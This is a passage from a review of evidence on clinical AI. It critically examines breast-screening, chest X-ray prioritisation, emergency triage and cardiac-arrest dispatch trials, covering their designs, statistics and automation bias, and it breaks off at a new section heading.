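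The case for having clinicians read a scan before they see the AI's output is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Pesapane's experiment, altered advice misled radiologists in 36% of readings when it came first and 34% when it came second. Recording a first opinion does little good if the radiologist then abandons it, but it does make the change visible, so a department could require a second reader whenever someone drops a suspicious finding after seeing the AI's result. In worklist prioritisation, only scores, marks and explanations can be withheld until after the first reading, because the flag has already determined which scan the radiologist opens.

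The better evidence favours showing clinicians information that helps them tell one case from another, either a rating from an independent check or reasoning specific enough to compare with the image. A hospital should choose between displays by counting missed and needless treatments separately, not by asking clinicians which display they trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they also saw where the AI was uncertain, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. The faster reviews were a benefit if the outlines were good, but if the outlines were poor, the display had led physicians to check them less.

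## Trials in breast screening and chest X-ray

The experiments described so far used selected cases and readers who knew they were being tested. In a trial, clinicians use the software on ordinary patients, and researchers can count the cancers found later. Four large studies have roughly followed this approach, each using the AI's output for a different purpose.

In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads low-scoring mammograms. Its results are in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026).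 *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of software that warns radiologists after they mark a suspicious mammogram as normal. LungIMPACT tested worklist prioritisation for chest X-rays in five English hospital trusts, and its results are in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

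An average across studies with such different designs means little. A systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled MASAI with two other breast-screening studies and found a detection rate 13% higher with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 17% lower to 55% higher. The reviewers published the figure for completeness and advised against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

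### How much worse is acceptable

A way of reading images that saves a lot of work can be worth using even if it finds no more cancers, provided it doesn't find many fewer. Researchers test this with a non-inferiority trial, in which they decide beforehand the largest worsening they would accept, called the margin. They call the new method non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin.

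The breast-screening studies used quite different margins. The 5% for AITIC comes from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| Study and measure | Worst change allowed | Observed change (95% confidence interval) | Non-inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, interval cancers | 20% more | 12% fewer (35% fewer to 18% more) | Yes |
| AITIC, cancers detected | 5% fewer | 15% more (7% to 24% more) | Yes |
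| AITIC, women recalled | 5% more | 15% more (9% to 21% more) | No |
| PRAIM, cancers detected | 10% fewer | 18% more (6% to 31% more) | Yes |
| PRAIM, women recalled | 10% more | 2.5% fewer (6.5% fewer to 1.7% more) | Yes |

The margin is a value judgement, like the ratio of harms used to set a threshold. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that MASAI's 20% margin reflects the trade-off between reading workload and interval cancers. The trial met this margin narrowly. Its result rules out a 20% rise in interval cancers but not a 15% rise, which would be about 3 more per 10,000 women. The same result would not have met a 10% margin.

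Passing a non-inferiority test doesn't show that the new method is better. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, but there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference well within chance.

A failed noninferiority test can mean either that the trial was too small to tell or that the new method is worse than the margin allows. AITIC's recall result is the second kind, because its whole confidence interval lies beyond the 5% margin.

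### One reader for most mammograms

In MASAI's AI group, the radiologist knew the score from the start, but the software marked suspicious regions only for scores of 8 to 10. The researchers also told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned women to the groups after the radiographer took the images. The screening figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

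| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the interval cancer rate stayed within the non-inferiority margin. This is the best evidence so far that a screening programme can use an AI score to assign fewer readers to low-risk mammograms, as long as one reader still examines each.

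The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening, which for the AI group is 338 out of 420. The control group had 355 cancers in all, although randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Some of the 65 additional cancers may be due to chance. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have surfaced at the next screening round or later, or that would never have troubled the woman. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, but only the first is a benefit; the second is overdiagnosis. In situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, are where one would expect overdiagnosis. The AI group had 68 of these against 45 in the control group, although about half of the increase was in high-grade disease. The interval cancer rate does not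 have this problem, which is a good reason to make it the main outcome.

Measured sensitivity also depends on how long researchers follow up after screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software retrospectively on British mammograms. The first reader's sensitivity was only 44%, partly because follow-up lasted 39 months, and a longer follow-up means more cancers are counted as missed.

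Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of missed cases, because many were not visible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images for 46 interval cancers, knowing where each cancer later appeared. They judged that the original readers had clearly missed 17% of the cancers, and they could see no sign of another 41%. If MASAI's interval cancers were similar, each group would contain only about 15 clear misses, far too few to compare. The trial therefore puts an upper limit on the total harm from AI-supported reading, but it doesn't measure how many visible cancers the single readers overlooked.

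Lång and colleagues had hoped to use the prevalence effect that Evans and colleagues measured. They expected that showing radiologists the scores would reduce false alarms on low-risk mammograms and missed cancers on high-risk ones. In their interim report, they concluded that access to the scores had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate hadn't changed. But automation bias can also lead radiologists to miss cancers when a low score reassures them, and those misses leave the false positive rate unchanged or even lower it.

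A direct test would take mammograms with the same AI score and compare the cancers missed by readers who saw the score with those missed by readers who didn't. MASAI can't yet provide this comparison because the researchers didn't run the software on the control group's mammograms during the trial. Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is now running the software on those mammograms and checking which interval cancers were visible in retrospect.

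Other programmes may not get the same result. All the scans were read at one centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. The breast radiologist Wendie Berg told Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, that the trial covered a single screening round, so it isn't clear whether the benefit will last. A newer version of the software may not help much with missed cancers. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A hospital that upgraded would therefore send more of the cancers that readers already find to a second reader, but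 about the same share of those they miss.

### The mammograms nobody would read

A randomised trial of rule-out triage would leave thousands of women's mammograms unread by radiologists before anyone knew whether this was safe. AITIC instead used a paired design, in which each mammogram went through both standard reading and an AI strategy. In standard reading, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI strategy, the same software as in MASAI scored each mammogram. Those scoring 1 to 7 were classed as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women therefore had standard reading. When it found a cancer in a mammogram that the AI strategy had classed as normal, the woman still got her diagnosis, and the researchers knew that rule-out triage would have missed the cancer.

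Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. In a randomised trial, one group may by chance contain more women with cancer. In a paired trial the women are the same, and only the cancers on which the two strategies disagree affect the result. OncoDaily's figures give this breakdown:

| | Found by AI strategy | Not found by AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Found by standard reading | 174 | 24 |
| Not found by standard reading | 54 | Unknown |

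The AI strategy found 228 cancers (7.3 per 1,000 women) with 63.6% fewer readings than standard reading, which found 198 (6.3 per 1,000). *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it, but the figure comparable to 54 is 24, the total the AI strategy missed. Of these, 11 were in the low-risk group of 19,917 mammograms, which no radiologist would have opened. Two radiologists read the other 13 with AI support and did not find them. Automation bias may explain some of those 13, but two pairs of radiologists reading the same mammograms without AI would also disagree on some cancers, and the trial had no second unaided reading to show how many.

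The headline result combines rule-out triage with AI-supported reading, which a programme could adopt separately. An unread mammogram can't lead to a detected cancer or a recall, so all 54 additional cancers and all the additional recalls came from the third of mammograms that radiologists read with AI support. Rule-out triage alone saved 39,834 readings and missed 11 cancers, or 5.6% of those that standard reading found. A programme that used the AI support but kept reading the low-risk group as before would have found about 239 cancers instead of 228.

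MASAI's arrangement, in which one radiologist reads the low-risk group, lies in between. ScreenPoint Medical reports that for 91% of the missed cancers, evidently 10 of the 11, only one of the two standard readers saw anything suspicious. A single radiologist would therefore have found roughly 6 of the 11, with half as many readings. This estimate assumes that the radiologist would read as carefully as the standard readers, who did not know the mammograms had low scores.

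Several of these studies show how many cancers radiologists found among the mammograms that the software considered low-risk:

| Low-risk group | Mammograms | Cancers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI interim analysis, one radiologist who saw the score | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in 5,100 |
| AITIC, standard mammography, two radiologists without AI | about 10,760 | 2 | 1 in 5,400 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis, two radiologists without AI | about 9,150 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 |
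| PRAIM, at least one of two radiologists using the AI viewer | 154,891 | 20 | 1 in 7,700 |
| PRAIM, neither radiologist using the AI viewer | 107,164 | 25 | 1 in 4,300 |

Tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast from several X-rays, stands out. The numbers are small, but 9 versus 2 in groups of similar size is a strong reason not to assume that a threshold tested on ordinary mammograms suits tomosynthesis. The AI strategy also didn't significantly raise detection in the tomosynthesis examinations, so there was no clear gain to offset the loss.

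Both trials suggest that roughly one in 5,000 low-risk ordinary mammograms contains a findable cancer, so single reading would take about 5,000 readings to find one. In the hypothetical programme used earlier to compare thresholds, someone who accepted that many readings to find one more cancer would have chosen to read every examination. A programme short of radiologists may reasonably choose not to, but a rise in the cancer detection rate that had a different cause doesn't show whether it should.

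The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at 13%, which works out to about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers. Whether the extra recalls are justified depends partly on how many of the additional cancers would have done harm. The AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones.

A paired design can't use interval cancers to show how much one strategy's additional misses matter to patients. If either strategy finds a cancer, doctors treat it, so nobody can observe what would have happened under the other strategy alone. Only cancers that both strategies missed, in the table's unknown cell, can appear later as interval cancers, and they count as misses for both. AITIC therefore measures the additional misses from rule-out triage better than MASAI could, but not their effect on patients. ScreenPoint Medical states that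 neither US nor European regulators have approved the software for use without a human reader.

### A warning after the first verdict

PRAIM's software used two thresholds. The worklist tagged the 57% of mammograms that scored below the lower threshold as "normal". The higher threshold picked out the most suspicious 1.5%. For these, the radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing any AI output. If the radiologist marked it as normal, a warning appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist had to keep or change the verdict.

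Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the results were as follows:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score above the higher threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist marked it normal and saw the warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

A warning appeared for fewer than one mammogram in 100, and one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Few of the triage systems described so far require so little work from the radiologist for each cancer. The work is low because the threshold is high and because the warning is timed so that a radiologist who has already spotted the cancer never sees it.

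Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but that number is an upper limit. In German programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and a consensus meeting discusses any that either finds suspicious, so the other radiologist would probably have caught some of the 204. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 warnings, and nobody will know how many of those were correct until the researchers have followed the women for two or three years.

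The "normal" tag can cause the false reassurance that lowered detection in the eye-tracking experiment, because radiologists see it before they read the mammogram. The warning appears only when a radiologist is about to call a mammogram normal, so it can't have this effect. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. Much of this difference is probably justified, since mammograms with the tag are easier to read.

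The bottom two rows of the low-risk table allow a rough check of whether a normal result from the software reassures radiologists. The software had judged both sets of mammograms normal, and radiologists using the AI viewer found cancer in them a little over half as often as those using ordinary viewers. At the ordinary viewers' rate, the AI viewer group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. This looks like automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. The difference is statistically borderline, and the radiologists with the AI viewer recalled slightly more of these women (12 per 1,000 against 11), which reassured radiologists would be unlikely to do. The difference may instead come from the women or the radiologists in the two groups.

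They may have differed because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it to get quickly through the mammograms tagged normal, then went back to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. As a result, the control group contained more of the suspicious mammograms.

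The researchers corrected for this by weighting the mammograms. They estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the AI viewer for a mammogram with or without the "normal" tag, and gave the most weight to mammograms for which either choice was about equally likely. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Afterwards they were 6.7 and 5.7, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the correction. Eisemann and colleagues tested it in several ways, including with a sham intervention that showed almost no effect, as it should, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction. The count of 204 cancers found after a warning does not depend on the weighting.

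Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. As in AITIC, the gain comes from the mammograms that radiologists read, and it more than offsets the 20 cancers that would have been missed in the rest. The calculation doesn't count cancers in the "normal" group that the radiologists also missed.

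### Faster reports and unchanged diagnoses

LungIMPACT included 93,326 X-rays requested by general practitioners, each reported by a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer. The researchers randomised whole days at each hospital to have AI prioritisation on or off. When it was on, the software sent a notification to the worklist for each X-ray it found abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. Reporters could see the AI's marks and findings on all days, so the trial isolates the effect of prioritisation and can't show how the AI's findings affected the accuracy of the reports.

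| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| To CT scan, scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to report changed significantly, and patients' cancers were at similar stages in both groups. This is probably because reporting takes up so little of the pathway. Even if all thirteen hours had carried through to diagnosis, patients would have gained only half a day, about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 days. To gain that much, the early report would have had to lead to something else, such as a CT scan before the patient left the hospital. England's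 guidelines recommend this, but only 172 patients in the whole trial had a same-day CT scan, split almost equally between the groups.

Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran it, that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". An earlier trial by some of the same researchers supports him. Radiographers reported chest X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones straight to a same-day CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but it shows that early reports can help patients when the hospital is ready to act on them.

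Woznitza and colleagues say they have shown conclusively that prioritisation had no impact. This is fair for time to CT, where the confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 7%. For time to diagnosis, based on 558 cancers, the interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so a saving of a week is possible, though nothing else in the data suggests one.

Even the 13 hours may overstate what a hospital would gain by using prioritisation every day. X-rays from days with and without prioritisation probably shared a reporting queue, since a report takes two days. If so, flagged X-rays from a Tuesday with prioritisation could have been reported before X-rays from a Monday without it, and some of the difference would come from making the comparison group wait longer. Unflagged X-rays should also wait longer, according to queueing theory, but the published results do not separate them from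 flagged ones.

### The cancers behind the disagreements

LungIMPACT's researchers also compared the AI's findings with the final report for every X-ray. The two disagreed on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). This figure overstates the problem, because the software looks for 29 kinds of finding and a disagreement on any one of them counts, even if both the AI and the reporter considered the X-ray abnormal. Experienced thoracic radiologists and reporting radiographers then reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays and found nothing that needed action in 21,511.

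The paper's summary gives 6,750 X-rays with actionable findings, or 23.9% of the disagreements. This number appears to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. The categories of finding that needed action add up to 4,994, or 19% of the X-rays reviewed. Most were incidental findings for the general practitioner. Reviewers suspected lung cancer in 672 X-rays, and 232 of those patients had it.

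For patients with lung cancer, the researchers also compared the AI's classification of the X-ray as normal or abnormal with the reporter's. The table gives the number of patients and the median time from X-ray to diagnosis.

| | AI abnormal | AI normal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter abnormal | 450 patients, 38 days | 22 patients, 50 days |
| Reporter normal | 53 patients, 106 days | 33 patients, 177 days |

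For the 53 patients in the lower left, the reporter may have ignored a correct AI output. The reporter could see the AI's findings but still called the X-ray normal, and half of these patients waited more than three months for a diagnosis. In another 22 patients, the reporter found something on an X-ray that the AI had called normal. If staff had followed up every X-ray that either the reporter or the AI called abnormal, they would have covered 525 of the 558 cancers instead of the 472 that the reporters identified.

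The 53 look less like plain mistakes for several reasons. "Abnormal" means any abnormality, so in some patients the AI may have marked an enlarged heart rather than the tumour. The cancers were probably subtler than the 450 that everyone noticed, which would have delayed diagnosis anyway. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by the reporter so far, though they have not finished examining these cases. Even so, they consider this group the most worth investigating. In their figures, about four in five disagreements led to nothing, so most of the effort of following up every one would be wasted.

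The trial is less informative about reporters who follow a wrong output. When the AI classified a cancer patient's X-ray as normal, reporters still found something abnormal in 22 of 55 cases, so they weren't simply copying it. In some of the other 33, the tumour was invisible or hadn't yet grown, and in others the reporter might have seen it if the AI hadn't classified the X-ray as normal. Telling these cases apart would require a comparison with reporters who had no AI, but every reporter in LungIMPACT had it. Auditing disagreements, which a later section considers, can't find these 33 patients, because the AI and the reporter agreed that their X-rays were normal. The researchers identified them only by following patients until June 2025 to see who developed cancer.

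## Studies in emergency departments and ambulance dispatch

In LungIMPACT, saving thirteen hours in the reporting queue did not measurably change when patients were diagnosed or treated, because they still had weeks of other waits ahead. But thirteen hours is longer than most emergency department visits. When someone phones about a cardiac arrest, seconds matter, because the caller has to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

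The triage level also decides where a patient goes. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) report that US emergency departments usually evaluate patients at levels 1 and 2 immediately and often send those at levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area, where staff treat them quickly. Patients at level 3 tend to wait longest. A seriously ill patient wrongly placed at level 3 therefore loses time, while one wrongly placed at level 4 may be seen sooner, but by staff who expect minor problems.

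A radiologist and an AI look at the same image, but a triage nurse sees the patient and the software doesn't. It works from what someone has entered: age, vital signs, the main complaint and perhaps the nurse's notes. The nurse has 3 to 5 minutes to weigh all this, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, but can also notice grey skin or laboured breathing. One would expect the two together to do better than either alone. A study at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York, summarised in epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), found otherwise. Nurses and a model each predicted which patients the hospital would admit, over 46,912 visits. The published percentages imply the following for every 1,000 visits, of which about 196 ended in admission:

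| | Admissions predicted | Admissions missed | Wrongly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 127 | 69 | 115 |
| Model | 139 | 57 | 89 |

Combining the nurses' judgments with the model's predictions did not improve on the model alone. The notes and vital signs may already have contained most of what the nurses had seen, or their observations may have mattered more for judging urgency than for predicting admission.

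The greatest difficulty for researchers here is that no test can confirm how urgent a patient's condition was, as a biopsy can confirm cancer. They usually judge urgency by later events, such as intensive care, emergency surgery, admission or death, but triage affects all of these. For example, two patients might arrive with equally severe asthma. One is assigned level 2, is treated at once and goes home that evening. The other is assigned level 3, waits three hours and ends up in intensive care. Judged by these outcomes, the first patient looks over-triaged and the second under-triaged. A program trained on such records could learn that patients like the first can wait, even though they did well only because they were treated promptly.

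### TriageGO in three emergency departments

TriageGO predicts three of these later events: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge, and hospital admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, the program recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and can choose another level.

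Taylor and colleagues reported on its introduction at three US emergency departments in the journal *NEJM AI* in February 2025. They compared the 180 days before the start at each site with 180 days after it. The starts were staggered between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin's team, which includes Taylor, repeats the main figures on patient flow:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
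| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses moved many patients out of the slow middle group and into the fast track. The number at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, even though visits rose by almost 8,000. If nurses recognised more of the critically ill, they did it by changing which patients they put at those levels.

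Some evidence suggests that they did. Hinson and colleagues published a companion report on a multisite introduction of the same tool, which included changes in the sensitivity of triage for critical illness. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) used such figures to project fewer missed cases among some minority groups and patients with limited English, but rated the report at serious risk of bias because it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. A critically ill patient also counts as missed whether the nurse chose level 3 or level 5, so a rise in sensitivity would not show how many critically ill patients were placed at the lowest levels. The largest change at these hospitals was the 12,366 additional visits at levels 4 and 5, and the safety of the tool depends heavily on how many of those patients later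 needed intensive care.

The finding of shorter stays also lacks a control group. After adjusting for other differences, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the software. The three sites started using it at different times, so one bad winter is unlikely to explain the result at all of them. But hospitals changed unusually quickly from 2021 to 2023, and staffing or bed availability could have improved during that time. The researchers also credit the software with making room for the additional visits. Stays that are 15.6 minutes shorter would free capacity for about 5% more patients, or roughly 4,300 of the 7,795 additional visits in their economic analysis, so something else must account for the rest.

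The hospital has a financial interest in the tool whether or not it finds more critical illness. The additional visits raised the departments' operating margin by $12.6 million under one accounting method and $0.9 million under another. Two of the researchers, Levin and Hinson, are entitled to royalties and work for a subsidiary of Danaher, which sells the tool and funded the economic study.

An earlier study also found less missed illness. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm*, tested a similar tool with written explanations in a prospective cohort. The rate at which staff mis-triaged critically ill patients was 0.9% with the tool and 1.2% with the traditional system. A benefit of that size is plausible, but a modest difference between the two groups of patients could also produce it.

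### Eighteen thousand patients in Istanbul

Random allocation would remove most of these doubts, and the study in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) appears to have used it. Over 23 days in late 2024, nurses at a very busy public hospital in Istanbul triaged 6,000 adults with Infermedica, an AI system that asks about symptoms and gives a risk score. They triaged another 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index and 6,000 with the Manchester Triage System, which uses flowcharts and five colours. A computer assigned patients to the three groups, balancing age and sex.

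| | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Poor risk" patients | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Average wait for a physician | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The difference in the first row casts doubt on the other rows. "Poor risk" means severely abnormal vital signs, life-threatening symptoms or a need for immediate treatment. Boğa says that the definition was the same for all three groups, so random allocation should have given each group about the same share of poor-risk patients. With 6,000 patients in a group, chance can't plausibly produce 9.9% in one and 20.0% in another. Either sicker patients went to the Manchester group, which would explain much of its higher complication rate, or the triage system influenced who was labelled poor risk. If the triage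 system influenced the label, the label can't be used to check whether the groups were alike, and the statistical adjustment is doubtful too, because it included the triage category.

The account of the allocation is also hard to follow. Boğa excluded people who came back during the study period and those transferred elsewhere after treatment. Nobody can know either at triage, so at least part of the selection must have happened afterwards. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient, and waived consent on the grounds that the study involved no intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital's standard triage was a three-colour scale, not any of the three systems compared. Boğa calls the design observational in several places, and it is safer to treat it that way.

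Several of the outcomes are implausible in themselves. The paper gives an odds ratio of 0.39 for death in the emergency department with Infermedica compared with Manchester, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.47. An interval that narrow requires at least about 350 deaths among the 6,000 patients triaged with Manchester, or about 6%. Normally, well under 1% of patients die during an emergency department visit, and this study excluded everyone who needed immediate lifesaving treatment.

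The error rates come from a review of 300 charts per group, yet the table reports them as 57, 130 and 162 errors among 6,000 patients. In 300 charts, those rates would mean about 3, 7 and 8 errors, too few to support the paper's claim of a highly significant difference. All satisfaction scores were between 8 and 10 in the Infermedica group, between 7 and 9 in the second group, and between 6 and 8 in the Manchester group. Scores from thousands of real patients rarely fall within such narrow ranges, and the paper doesn't explain why these did.

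Boğa warns against drawing causal conclusions and names staff enthusiasm for a new system as one possible bias, but the study's problems go beyond these caveats. It shouldn't count as evidence that AI triage reduces deaths, despite its size and the word "randomized" in its abstract.

### A correct alert on an emergency call

A Danish trial had a much better design and directly tested whether a correct alert changes what people do. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied software that listens to calls to Copenhagen's emergency number. Every second, it recalculates the probability that the call is about a cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, the computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it, or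 accept it and immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

The software flagged 5,847 of the 169,049 calls it processed over 16 months, and 5,242 of those entered the trial. The researchers then kept only the arrests that Denmark's cardiac arrest registry confirmed, leaving out cases such as those where someone had started resuscitation before calling. That left 654 calls, all of which the software had flagged correctly.

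| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The difference in recognition was 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.6 to 6.8, so the alerts might have prevented more than half of the missed arrests or none. The researchers had planned for a gain of 10 points, which turned out to be impossible because dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of these arrests. The calls that the software flagged were mostly ones that a trained listener would recognise anyway.

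The timing is stronger evidence that dispatchers did not act on the alerts. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared. If they had accepted every alert immediately, they would have recognised arrests an average of 20 seconds sooner and caught the 22 arrests they missed.

The dispatchers had good reason to hesitate, even though this looks like the failure to follow a correct flag. Fewer than one in five alerts was right across all the flagged calls, including those the researchers later excluded. A dispatcher who responds to an alert by asking another question about the patient's breathing is checking it, which is what designers of other triage systems want clinicians to do. Here the check took about as long as reaching the conclusion without help. As far as the paper describes it, the screen didn't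 show which words had triggered the alert, so the dispatcher had to start from the beginning.

Whether dispatchers should have acted on every alert depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional arrest caught. Acting on every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac arrest response, or 28 for each additional arrest. Urgent dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. Many services would accept this, since a patient in cardiac arrest dies within minutes without treatment. But those services could send the ambulance automatically while the dispatcher keeps asking questions, which would not require anyone to trust the alert.

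Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers needed more training and that the software needed to give fewer false alerts. They also note that the same dispatchers handled both groups of calls and may have learned from the alerts to recognise arrests better without them, which would hide a benefit of the software. The software failed to process a quarter of all calls because its servers were too small for the load, though this affected cardiac arrests and other calls equally.

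### What the pooled figures project

Ashour's team reviewed the literature up to the end of 2025 and included 27 studies of AI and other digital triage. Only four, dating from 2018 to 2021, were similar enough to pool. The tools in those four studies predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults, with an average area under the curve of 0.874, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The team expects a new hospital to get between 0.80 and 0.92.

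In each of the four studies, the software outperformed conventional triage by 0.065 to 0.120. Part of that advantage comes from the measure. A five-level scale can't rank patients within a level, and at the TriageGO hospitals almost half of all patients were at level 3 before the tool arrived. The lower levels of the Emergency Severity Index also reflect expected workload more than danger to the patient. A continuous score for critical illness should therefore beat the index on this test even if nurses identify the sickest patients just as well.

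Hospitals need to know how many patients a given threshold would help or harm. Ashour and colleagues estimate in their review that, per 10,000 visits, AI triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations. They describe these figures as projections, and nobody has counted such patients in a department. In an invented example of the method, 5% of 10,000 patients are critically ill, nurses identify 70% of them, and software identifies 75%. The software therefore misses 25 fewer of the 500 than the nurses do. If its specificity is 89% and the nurses' is 90%, it also wrongly escalates 95 more of the other 9,500.

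Each input can change the result. When a study didn't report how common critical illness was, the reviewers assumed a figure, typically between 5% and 10%. At 10%, the software in the example would miss 50 fewer patients instead of 25, with no change in its accuracy. The sensitivities and specificities come mostly from old records, where the outcomes already reflect the care patients received as a result of earlier triage. Only one of the 14 prediction-model studies in the review had a low risk of bias.

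The method also assumes that the department follows every software recommendation. In Copenhagen, the same arithmetic would have projected that alerts raise recognition of the flagged arrests from 90.5% to 100%. In the trial, recognition with alerts was 93.1%, and even that difference may be due to chance. If nurses followed triage software as selectively, a projected reduction of 38 missed illnesses could shrink to about 10. There would probably be fewer false escalations too, since nurses would reject some of them. However, a nurse who accepts a reassuring recommendation could miss a patient whom they would have recognised alone, and a calculation that compares software with nurses does not count this error.

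### A language model reads the emergency record

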